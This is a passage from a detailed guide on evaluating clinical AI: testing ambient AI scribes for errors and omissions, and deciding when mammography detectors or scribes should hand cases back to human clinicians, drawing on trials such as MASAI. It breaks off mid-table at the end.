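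### Comparison with notes that people write

None of these figures shows whether a scribe is worse than the doctor it helps, because doctors also forget things and record them wrongly. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians. One person told Healthwatch that a clinic letter had been more accurate than earlier ones.

The US Veterans Health Administration made the most direct comparison of AI scribes with human note-takers. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), its researchers gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 humans, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one. The human notes scored higher for all five visits, and the AI notes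 did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

This is good evidence that an unedited draft is worse than a note from a person concentrating on writing it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary clinics, where the doctor has to examine the patient and write the note in the same few minutes. The raters also scored quality on a general scale instead of counting errors. Fox and colleagues cite an older study of emergency department notes in which two raters using the original version of that scale barely agreed.

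Fox and colleagues report that one supplier found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. Some of the apparent hallucinations in the doctors' notes may be things the doctor saw but didn't say aloud, which a reviewer with only a recording would take for inventions. Even so, doctors make mistakes too, so it is better to compare a scribe's error rate with theirs than with zero.

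Scribes may still be worth using for other reasons. In a randomised trial, Paul Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with usual note-writing. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) reports some improvement in measures of burnout, a mixed effect on time, and clinically significant inaccuracies with both products. The scribe groups covered 48,349 visits, but the researchers surveyed doctors about errors instead of auditing the notes, so the trial is much better evidence on burnout than on accuracy.

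### An acceptance test for a new site

NHS England expects a hospital or practice to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions before it adopts a scribe. It should also ask for the instructions given to the reviewers who counted the errors, since the rate means little without them. It should then run its own test, because its patients, accents, rooms and note templates will differ from those in the supplier's test.

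**Choosing the consultations.** The simplest design is a silent run, in which the scribe records consultations and drafts notes that clinicians never see, while they write their own notes as usual. Patients have to agree to the recording, but no draft can reach their records, and the site gets a human-written note for every consultation. The site should recruit at least 20 clinicians and use consecutive appointments from each, so that nobody can pick the easy ones. It should include only consultations covered by the scribe's intended use. If the site wants to use the scribe for telephone calls, it should test enough calls to report their results separately.

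Two hundred ordinary consultations may not include a retracted treatment or an inaudible answer about allergies. The site should therefore add about 20 acted consultations in its own rooms, each with a known trap. Useful traps include:

- a drug whose name sounds like another
- a negative test result
- a companion who mentions his own symptoms
- a treatment that the doctor proposes and then withdraws
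- a test that nobody has booked yet
- a telephone call with no examination

Results from acted consultations need a separate line in the report, because the error rate depends on how many traps the testers set. Acted consultations also aren't enough by themselves. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) describes an audit of scribes recommended by the provincial government, based on tests with two simulated conversations. The auditor general found incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated content. These errors are worrying, but two conversations are too few to give a useful error rate.

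**Choosing the reviewers.** Two clinicians from the same specialty should review every consultation separately. Neither should have taken part in it or have ties to the supplier. They first listen to the recording and list the facts that the note should contain. Only then do they open the two notes, which have the same layout and no label showing which is the scribe's. Making the list first is the best protection against overlooking omissions. An LLM judge can't replace this step, because it tends to overlook omissions too. A third clinician settles disagreements, which will be common. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only modestly about whether flagged errors were real.

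The clinician who held the consultation should then answer questions about anything in the human note that nobody said aloud. If the doctor saw an examination finding and wrote it down without mentioning it aloud, it counts neither as a hallucination in the human note nor as an omission by the scribe. The doctor will have to add such findings by hand once the scribe is in use.

Listening to 200 recordings of ten-minute appointments takes each reviewer 33 hours, not counting any reading. A small practice could share the work with neighbouring practices that use the same version and template. Fox and colleagues have also released their automated method, which cost about $530 to run on 565 notes. It could search a second time for inventions and wrong doses, if the site has agreements that allow it to send transcripts to the model companies.

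Three levels are enough for a severity scale. The definitions below follow the scale that Fox and colleagues used. In that study, two clinicians matched the AI grades in 25 of 32 cases and never differed by more than one level. The examples apply the scale to the woman with the breast lump.

| Level | If nobody corrected the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | It could plausibly change treatment or safety | Leaves out the sister's breast cancer; puts the lump in the wrong breast |
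| Supporting | The record would be worse, but care would probably stay the same | Says the lump appeared "recently" when she said three weeks ago |
| Peripheral | Nothing would follow from it | Leaves out a remark about parking |

The reviewers also need written rules for arguable cases before they start, including whether a fact in the wrong section counts as an omission and whether a reasonable inference counts as a hallucination. For a first test, it is safer to count both as errors. The same rules must apply to the human notes.

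**Reporting the result.** The main figure should be the share of notes with at least one critical error, with its 95% interval. Suppose reviewers find a critical error in 5% of the drafts:

| Drafts reviewed | Drafts with a critical error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |

The site should choose its limit before the test and require the upper end of the interval to be below that limit. With a limit of 10%, the scribe would pass on 200 drafts but not on 100, although the observed rate is the same. These intervals assume that notes are independent, but notes from one clinician tend to resemble each other. A statistician should therefore also calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole clinicians, which usually makes it wider.

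A report for the invented Scribe S might read:

> We tested Scribe S, version 2.0, with the standard GP template in 200 consecutive face-to-face consultations with 25 GPs. Two GPs from another practice checked every note against the recording, using the attached rules. They found at least one critical error in 10 scribe drafts (5.0%, 95% interval 2.7% to 9.0%) and 12 GP notes (6.0%, 95% interval 3.5% to 10.2%). Of the 20 drafts from acted consultations, 18 had no critical error, one recorded a withdrawn prescription as issued, and one listed a companion's medicine as the patient's.

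A difference of two notes in 200 is far too small to show that the scribe is more accurate than the GPs. The drafts are within the 10% limit, but the practice should not start using the scribe until the supplier has fixed the errors involving the withdrawn prescription and the companion's medicine, and the new version has passed those two scripts several times. The test also covers only unedited drafts. The practice would have to give its GPs drafts with planted mistakes to find out how many errors they would catch.

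## When an image should go to a human reader

A detector returns a score for almost any image it can open, including images it should not have received. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which images the software may handle and which must go to a person. In a handover, the product makes no decision and passes the case, with a reason, to a person in a named role.

The software should first check whether the image is within its intended use and good enough to read. It should then check whether the image resembles those the developer used to build the network. Only then should it check whether the score is clear enough to act on, because an unsuitable image can still get a very clear score.

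### Intended use and image quality

A short program can do most of this check without AI by comparing the mammogram file's header with the intended-use statement. The header lists the machine, the view, the side and usually the patient's age. For the invented Detector D, the program would stop images from machines other than models A and B, sets with a missing view, and images of women younger than 50 or older than 70. The radiographer or the appointment system has to supply information the header lacks, such as symptoms, implants or previous surgery.

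Other software can measure blur and check that the image includes the nipple and the chest muscle, which shows that the radiographer positioned the breast properly. This works best while the woman is still in the room, because the radiographer can repeat a bad image straight away.

This check will miss an unrecorded implant or a sharp, complete image on which the network misclassifies a cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers that screening had missed in patients with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, the tiny metal markers that doctors leave at a biopsy site. The detector gave eight of these examinations a low score and marked the cancer in only three. Radiologists had also missed all 18, so these were unusually hard cases. Still, a hospital could reasonably send such patients' images to human readers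 even if the manufacturer's intended use includes these patients.

### Images unlike the development data

An out-of-distribution case is an input unlike the data the developer used to build and test the product. The network converts each image into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score, and the software can use these lists to find such cases. The developer stores the lists for the development images, and the software measures how far each new image's list is from the nearest stored lists. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the image goes to a human reader. If the developer sets the limit so that 99% of ordinary images fall within it, the software will hand over about 100 of every 10,000 ordinary images, as well as the unusual images that exceed the limit.

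This can catch a new machine, a change in image processing or an object lying across the breast. It might have caught the Philips mammograms that ProFound AI scored too low in Switzerland, if the developer really had used few Philips images.

However, the distance measures how unusual an image is, not whether its score is right. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the source of a mammogram remained detectable even after researchers had processed all the images in the same way, so a check may react to a harmless difference between hospitals. More dangerously, the check will pass an ordinary image from a familiar machine that contains a small cancer hidden in normal-looking tissue, because such an image is not unusual.

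A modest change that affects every image can also pass, because no single image looks strange enough to be flagged. Kelly and colleagues noticed the shift at the London sites from the overall recall rate, not from any one mammogram.

A hospital can test this check before using it on patients by sending it images that should fail, such as mammograms from an unsupported machine and a few chest X-rays. The hospital should also send several hundred ordinary mammograms to see how many the check hands over to a human reader unnecessarily.

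### A score clear enough to act on

In selective prediction, a product answers only when its confidence is high enough and hands the other cases to a human reader. Coverage is the share of cases it keeps. Reducing coverage should reduce the error rate among those cases, but only if the product's errors are concentrated among its least confident answers.

*RetinaGuard* (2026) tested several ways of handing over cases to a human reader in software that screens the retina for eye diseases. The simplest was to refer the cases with the lowest confidence.

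| Cases referred | Errors caught, out of 229 | Error rate among the remaining cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.8% |
| 10% | 33 | 34.0% |
| 20% | 68 | 31.4% |
| 30% | 99 | 29.0% |

Referring 30% of cases at random would have caught about 69 errors, so using the confidence scores caught only 30 more. The software made the other 130 errors with higher confidence, so those cases were not referred. A cancer detector for mammograms can fail in the same way, although eye screening is a different task. A very low score counts as high confidence that a woman is healthy, so a cancer with a very low score looks like one of the easiest cases.

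Learned deferral adds a second model to try to deal with this. The developer trains it on past cases with known answers from both the detector and radiologists, and it learns to send each case to whichever is more likely to be right. It could send a case to a radiologist even when the detector is confident, if the detector often gets that type of case wrong, or leave an uncertain case with the detector if radiologists do no better. But it needs many examples of each type of error, which are scarce for rare cancers, and it may misjudge radiologists whose answers weren't in its training data. The software company Vara (2026) describes a simpler scheme called decision referral, which automates the most confident assessments and defers harder ones to the radiologist.

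Suppliers may also show the radiologist an estimate of how reliable each AI reading is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports that one such tool had a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, which means that 94.6% of the women it judged negative were free of cancer. That value would be low in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, declaring all 10,000 healthy gives a negative predictive value of 99.4%. The test set must have contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does, so a screening service can't use the figure to judge how safe it is to clear anyone.

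### Setting a threshold from past cancers

Conformal methods set a threshold by ranking the scores of past cases. Suppose a hospital has the detector's scores for 199 past cancers, sorted from lowest to highest. The next cancer's score has 200 possible positions: below all of them, above all of them or between two adjacent scores. If the new cancer comes from the same mix as the old ones, each position is equally likely. Ten of the positions lie below the tenth lowest score, so flagging every image that scores at or above it misses at most 10 in 200 new cancers on average, a sensitivity of at least 95%.

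If a hospital sets its threshold at the *k*th lowest score among *n* past cancers, the expected miss rate is at most *k*/(*n* + 1). A target of 99% sensitivity therefore requires at least 99 past cancers, even if the hospital uses the lowest score.

The 95% is an expected value, so a hospital's true sensitivity may be lower. If many hospitals each followed this recipe with their own 199 cancers, about one in ten would have a true sensitivity below 93%. A hospital that wants to be at least 90% sure of reaching 95% should use the sixth lowest score instead, and accept more flags. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes both kinds of guarantee for fire and smoke alarms. Both require new cases to resemble the old ones, which may not hold if the hospital gets a new X-ray machine or if its list of past cancers leaves out interval cancers. The 95% is also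 an average over all cancers, so sensitivity may be much lower in dense breasts.

*A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) shows why a threshold needs testing on new cases. Its researchers set the threshold at the lowest score of any cancer in their test set, which would have cleared 43.8% of the examinations without missing a cancer. It would have missed none only because they chose it after seeing those cancers, and a new cancer could score lower.

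A guarantee can also limit errors as a share of all cases, when the hospital cares about the error rate among the cases the tool keeps. With a target of 5%, *RetinaGuard* kept 37.7% of its test cases, and its errors on those cases made up 5.5% of all cases. That is close to the target, but about one in seven of the answers it kept was wrong.

When several diagnoses are possible, a conformal method can return a set of them instead of one, and hand the case to a human if the set contains more than one. In the cancer classification tasks in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set included the right diagnosis in 79.7% of the cases that the model had misclassified. In the other fifth, the clinician would have received a set without the right diagnosis. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify how a person should act on these sets,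 so the hospital has to decide.

### What clearing an image costs

Clearing an image automatically saves a reading but risks missing a cancer. It is justified only when:

probability of cancer × cost of a miss < cost of a reading

Suppose a reading costs £10 and the service puts the cost of a missed cancer, including the harm to the woman, at £20,000. The cost of a reading then equals the expected cost of skipping it when the probability of cancer is 10 ÷ 20,000, or 1 in 2,000 (0.05%). DenseBreast-info puts the chance of cancer at about 1 in 4,000 for a mammogram with no Transpara mark. The expected cost of clearing that mammogram without a reader is £5, so the rule allows clearance. For a finding with a 1 in 200 chance of cancer, the expected cost is £100, so somebody should read the image. If the service put the cost of a miss at £100,000, even the unmarked mammogram would need a reader.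 The screening programme should choose this value openly, since otherwise the supplier's default threshold will determine it.

The rule can be tried on data from *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026), in which Bernstein, Chung and colleagues ran Mirai, a freely available model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 past American mammograms. If Mirai had cleared every image that scored 0.05 or less, radiologists would have read 36% fewer images, and 49 women with cancer would have been cleared. Only 30 of these cancers count as a loss, because radiologists had missed the other 19 anyway. A threshold of 0.20 would have cut readings by 75% but missed 141 cancers that radiologists had caught.

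These totals hide how quickly the risk rises with the score:

| Mirai score | Images | Cancers that radiologists caught | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | 11,287 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Above 0.02, up to 0.03 | 12,759 | 9 | 0.07% |
| Above 0.03, up to 0.04 | 9,520 | 7 | 0.07% |
| Above 0.04, up to 0.05 | 7,561 | 12 | 0.16% |
| Above 0.05, up to 0.20 | 44,093 | 111 | 0.25% |

With a limit of 0.05%, only the first row qualifies, about 10% of all images. A service should apply the rule to each row separately, because combining a very safe group with a riskier one can make the riskier one look acceptable.

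Reading an image can also do harm by leading to an unnecessary recall. In the first row, radiologists recalled 593 women who did not have cancer, about 5% of the women in that row. If each of those recalls costs £200, a reading effectively costs about £20.50 and the limit rises to about 0.1%. The first three rows, which contain 29% of the images, then qualify. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) makes the general point that clearing some images reduces both the cancers found and the false alarms, provided radiologists read the remaining images as they did before.

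Bernstein and colleagues also consider what would happen if radiologists read the remaining images better. If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they now miss in those images, clearing 36% of all images would not increase the total number of missed cancers. But the 30% is an illustration and the true figure is unknown, so a hospital shouldn't count on this benefit.

### Two cancers in 5,000 images

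Suppose the tool clears 5,000 images in a trial run and later diagnoses reveal two cancers among them. The observed rate is 0.04%, just under the first limit of 0.05%. But if the true rate were 0.14%, about 3% of such runs would contain two cancers or fewer, so the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.14%. At that rate, the expected cost of clearing an image is £28, nearly three times the cost of reading it.

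If the observed rate stayed at 0.04%, the service would have to follow up about 200,000 cleared images before the upper end of the confidence interval fell below 0.05%. Even in the first row of the Mirai table, where radiologists caught two cancers among 11,287 images, the upper end is about 0.06%.

Shafie and colleagues built this kind of limit into their method. They trained a network to clear mammograms, recalculating the clearance threshold in each round and penalising any cancer that scored below or only slightly above it. In a test on 4,797 Canadian screening cases, the network cleared 19.7%, including at most two of the 119 cancers, but the 99% upper limit on the cancer rate among the cleared cases was 0.70%. Cancer was about four times as common in this collection as in ordinary screening, which raises the limit, but the result is still far too uncertain to justify leaving images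 unread.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for routing images by score comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers.

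In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7.0 scored examinations from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (7.2% of the total). The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to look at the images before turning on the software's marks. For roughly the highest-scoring 1%, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The software gave no score for 368 examinations (0.7%), mostly because it had failed, and examinations it had not processed were read in the usual way.

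| | AI-supported | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its screening found 29% more cancers.

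The main question was whether the reduction in readings would lead to more interval cancers. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method met the trial's standard for non-inferiority.

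This result makes an increase in interval cancers of more than 20% unlikely. It does not show that AI reduced them, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. An expert panel also notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant. The trial does not establish whether 20% was an acceptable margin for a programme. An 18% rise would mean about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

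The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening round would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and some might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive in situ cancers, which suggests that harmless cancers don't account for most of the difference. Finding a cancer one round earlier can help the woman, although the trial has not shown that it saves lives.

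The trial tested the routing, the marks and the instruction to recall together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from each. It also took place in one part of Sweden, with one make of X-ray machine and 16 radiologists, most of them very experienced. Newer software may route women differently. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 1.7 of Transpara gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 93.5% for version 2.1. Each version gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. Before installing an update, a hospital should check how many women would go to two readers under the new version.

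At least one radiologist read every image in MASAI, so a radiologist could still notice a cancer that the AI had scored 2. The trial therefore supports dropping the second reader for most women, but it did not test dropping both. An American clinic where only one radiologist reads each mammogram would save no readings by copying the trial's approach.

### Clearing images with no human reader

*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by Allegretto, describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. The AI strategy counted examinations as normal without a reading if Transpara 1.7 classified them as low risk. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. This would have reduced the number of readings by 63.6%. The strategy detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for the usual double reading, but it also raised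 the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%. In a group this size, that is about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that each examination also went through standard double reading. This design is good for comparing the two strategies on the same women because it reveals cancers that the software missed and the radiologists found. It also meant that the women did not depend on the software alone. The detection rates can't show how many women cleared by both strategies later had an interval cancer.

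The Córdoba researchers want more safeguards before anyone uses the method routinely. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes them calling for automated checks of image quality and continuous surveillance of the software. Both matter more when no radiologist reads the images, because a radiologist would normally notice a blurred one.

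A Norwegian study found similar results when it tested AI on 30,724 past examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up a three-dimensional image (described in Chae, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*). Sending only the high-risk examinations to a radiologist could have reduced human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. A programme that finds 600 cancers a year would miss about 16 of them.

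*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of studies from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence needed to replace the radiologist altogether does not yet exist. The Córdoba results are encouraging but don't change that conclusion, because the case for clearing images without a human reader depends on what happens to the cleared women over the following years. For now, a programme that wants to save time should keep one human reader for every image. England's EDITH trial does this by replacing only the second reader with software, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

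### A language model's stated confidence

A vision-language model could in principle hand over an image whenever its confidence is low, but this would work only if the model were less confident when it was wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the systems they tested were highly confident, on average, even in their wrong answers, so such a rule would probably have let many errors through. They measured the systems' internal probabilities, so a percentage that a model writes in its reply needs its own test.

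A hospital could instead ask the model the same question in several wordings and hand over the case if the answers disagree. This catches unstable answers but not an error that the model repeats every time. A model may also hand over obvious failures, such as a blank image, but not the dangerous ones. In tests by Gurram and colleagues, models that asked for a better image when given a blank one still reported many lesions that had been erased from the images.

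### The handover message

A handover protects the patient only if someone acts on it. The handover message should give the reason, the urgency, the recipient and what will happen if nobody responds. The times in this table are examples, and each service should set its own.

| Reason | Urgency | Recipient | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or blurred view | Before the woman leaves | Radiographer | The examination goes to two readers, who decide whether to repeat the image |
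| Outside the intended use, or the software failed | Within the normal reading time | Two readers | The screening manager reassigns the examination after two working days |
| Unlike the development data | Within the normal reading time | Two readers, with a copy to the person responsible for the detector | Same as above |
| Score between the thresholds | Within the normal reading time | Two readers | Same as above |
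| Very high score | Same day | Senior radiologist on duty | The system alerts the lead radiologist the next morning |

The reason should be specific enough to act on. "AI result unavailable" doesn't tell the reader whether the image is bad, the woman has an implant or the server was down. A message from Detector D might read:

> Detector D has not assessed this examination because the side view of the left breast is missing. By 5 pm on Wednesday, two duty readers at Site A need to assess the three available images and decide whether to invite the woman back for the fourth. If nobody has accepted the case by then, it goes to the screening manager. The system will hold the result letter until two readers have signed.

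The last sentence is the most important because the woman's result must stay open if nobody responds, and the system must never record a missing response as a normal result. The message should also leave out any score from an image that failed either of the first two checks, because a low score might reassure the reader even though nobody has tested what it means for such an image.

The system should send each handover message to a role covered by a rota and require a named person to accept the case. Otherwise the message can sit in the inbox of someone on holiday. Messages can also get lost, so the service needs a daily count that doesn't depend on them. The number of women screened should equal the number with a signed result plus the number with an open case. If 200 women attended, 188 have results and 11 have open cases, one woman is unaccounted for, and somebody has to trace her before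 the end of the day.

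## When a consultation should go back to the clinician

A detector gives each mammogram a score, so a hospital can set a threshold for handing it over to a human. An ambient scribe usually has several weaker signals from the recording, the transcript and the draft, rather than one score for the whole consultation. It can hand a single word or section back to the clinician and still draft the rest. The products that Fox and colleagues tested sometimes filled a gap with an invented detail when they could have left the gap open.

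### Matching the response to the problem

The scribe should use the smallest response that keeps false statements out of the record and makes any gap obvious. Withholding a whole note because of one unclear word makes the GP write it unnecessarily, while marking only one unclear word when half the recording is missing gives the GP a note that looks complete.

| Signal | Example | Smallest adequate response |
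|---|---|---|
| Low confidence in a minor word | A cough covers the name of the patient's employer | Mark the word as unclear |
| Low confidence in a word that affects treatment | Two drug names fit the sound | Ask the clinician which drug it was |
| A statement with no supporting passage in the transcript | Examination findings from a telephone call | Delete it and leave the section blank |
| Overlapping or unidentified speakers for much of the visit | Two relatives discuss their own medicines | Give the transcript without a summary |
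| Poor audio for much of the visit | A coat covers the microphone | Produce no note and say so at once |
| An interpreter, an unsupported language or a consultation type outside the intended use | The patient switches to Polish | Produce no note and say so at once |

The last response works only if the message arrives while the clinician still remembers the visit, ideally before the next patient comes in. It might read:

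> Scribe S recorded only 3 of the 11 minutes of this consultation and has not drafted a note. Please write the note now. The partial transcript is attached.

The practice also needs a daily list of appointments without a signed note, in case the GP misses the message.

Some of these signals can be found without AI, because the appointment system usually records whether a visit is by telephone and whether the practice has booked an interpreter. Using those records is safer than asking a language model to judge whether a consultation is suitable. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on transcripts of 45 real rehabilitation sessions, using instructions written for primary care. The model wrote no notes for 28 of them, rejecting those sessions as invalid clinical encounters.

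### One telephone call

Suppose the practice has tested Scribe S on telephone calls and added them to the tool's intended use. A GP calls a man about an itchy rash on his arms. He describes red, dry patches and says he has been using something that could be Cetraben, a moisturiser, or cetirizine, an antihistamine. The line breaks up as he answers the question about allergies, and a voice in the background mentions penicillin. The GP suggests a steroid cream, then decides to see the rash first.

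| Section | What the draft contains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| History | Itchy rash on both arms. Patient describes red, dry patches. Using Cetraben or cetirizine (unclear, 2:05). | Both names fit the sound |
| Allergies | Answer inaudible (3:12). An unidentified speaker mentioned penicillin. | Poor audio and an unknown voice |
| Examination | Blank | Nobody examined the patient |
| Plan | "Let's try a steroid cream" (4:40). "Leave the cream until I've seen it on Thursday" (6:05). | The second statement changes the first |

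The scribe then prompts the GP to say which product the man was using and whether he has any drug allergies. The GP can identify the product from memory or by playing a few seconds of the recording, but may have to ring the man back about allergies. Until the GP answers, the scribe must not record "no known allergies" or a penicillin allergy.

The scribe could keep only the later statement about the cream, but people also return to a plan they dropped earlier. The GP needs a few seconds to read both statements and delete the one that no longer applies.

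### How well confidence scores find wrong words

Speech-recognition software can give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a scribe could mark every word below a threshold. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested this with nine speech-recognition systems on 90 English recordings. Depending on the system, 41% to 55% of the marked words were wrong, and the marks covered 36% to 64% of the errors. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers used the correct transcripts to find the best threshold for each recording.

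They also had to leave out words that the software had dropped, since a missing word has no score. Dropped words can account for most of the transcription errors in a consultation. Nolan and Burke (2026) checked transcripts of 12 simulated visits in which medical students played the doctor (*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*). On average, the software got 73 of about 2,200 words wrong, and 51 of those were missing. Highlighting low-confidence words could not have revealed these omissions.

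Newer methods produce confidence scores that match accuracy more closely. On conversational speech, the method in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy from about 25 percentage points to 7.5. Noisy speech remained harder than clean speech. Even with better calibration, the wrong words may not have the lowest scores.

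Another approach is to train the speech model itself to output a placeholder for any stretch of speech it cannot make out, as Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did with a small model in *RAS*. They scored it by counting correct words and subtracting a penalty for errors, with a perfect score of 1. Each word hidden behind a placeholder lowered the score about half as much as a wrong word, a ratio they based on the preferences of 42 listeners.

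| Recordings | Original model | With a confidence threshold | Trained to leave gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Mixed English and Mandarin | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

Part of the large gain on mixed speech came from recognising more words correctly, not from the placeholders. Some of the listeners' samples were medical recordings, but the researchers did not test the model in a scribe or a clinic.

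### Noise, masks and accents

The US Veterans Health Administration's comparison of AI scribes with human note-takers included two visits with difficult audio. In a visit about back pain with background noise, the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. In a visit where the patient and clinician wore masks, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. The human note-takers had only the same recordings, so most of what mattered was still audible. Each condition was tested in only one visit, so we can't tell how much of either gap the noise or the masks caused.

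A practice can find its own noise limit by replaying an acted consultation with more and more background noise. The scribe should stop drafting before the noise reaches the level at which critical errors start to increase.

Accents caused less trouble in a British simulation described in *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*. One scribe drafted notes from 70 consultations with different accents, many of them in synthetic voices. The total number of errors did not differ significantly between accents, though a study this small could easily miss a modest difference. Most errors were omissions.

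Speech impairments had a much larger effect. The scribe transcribed people with a cleft palate well but was much less accurate for people with a phonological impairment, who swap or leave out speech sounds. These recordings were not consultations, so the researchers could test only the transcripts. The article calls for clear rules on switching the scribe off for high-risk speech, like the one in the intended-use statement for Scribe S.

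The scribe should also check each speaker's audio separately. In Nolan and Burke's recordings, the software got 7.2% of the patients' words wrong but only 1.9% of the students' words. The students did three-quarters of the talking, so an average for the whole visit would mostly reflect the clearer speaker.

### Other voices and interpreters

Nolan and Burke found that overlapping speech accounted for 19% of word errors, and that the software made mistakes at 7.3% of speaker changes. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's own. Another draft included a conversation about a different patient's chemotherapy orders, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss.

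Audio checks cannot detect an interpreter's errors, because an interpreter can say the wrong thing clearly. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged Spanish and English consultations in which the interpreter made 20 planned errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, the first scribe carried over 8 and the second carried over all 10.

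In one scenario, the doctor asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. Both notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, although the patient had never heard the question. In another scenario, one scribe picked up the patient's wheezing from the Spanish although the interpreter had left it out, so capturing both languages sometimes helps.

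The scribe should therefore stop drafting the summary whenever an interpreter is present. It may be able to detect an interpreter without relying on the booking. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a scribe in Singapore that labels the speaker and language of every word, and similar software could stop drafting when it detects a second language.

### Linking each statement to the conversation

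A scribe can link each sentence of the note to the passage in the transcript that supports it, so a GP who doubts a sentence can click on it and read that passage. If the software finds no supporting passage, it should delete the sentence. This would remove most invented examinations and diagnoses if the check is accurate, but another language model usually has to do the checking, and it can also be wrong.

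The links from the note to the transcript need three additions to be safe. The software must also search for later statements that contradict the supporting passage, to catch withdrawn treatments. Each link should play the audio as well as show the text, because a misheard drug name in the note will match the transcript. Finally, the software has to check the transcript for facts missing from the note, because an omitted fact has no sentence to click on.

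Hossain and colleagues built a search of that kind. Their software turns the transcript into a knowledge graph, a list of medical concepts with the passages that mention each one. It then compares the list with the draft note and prompts a language model to add whatever is missing. It can work with an existing scribe because it doesn't change how the scribe writes the first draft.

In the rehabilitation sessions, the notes included 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points more of the facts the therapists had written down themselves, or about one more fact per note. But the software added roughly 35 statements to each note to do this, and an LLM judge found no support in the transcript for a quarter of them. The judge may have missed some support, but a GP would still have a lot of new text to check. Showing the GP a short list of possible omissions would be safer than adding them to the note.

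### Asking the clinician

Cohen, Shah and colleagues at Amazon examined why facts were missing from AI-drafted notes for 3,000 real American primary care visits (*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, 2026). They compared each draft with the clinician's note.

| Why the fact was missing | Share of missing facts | Where it could come from |
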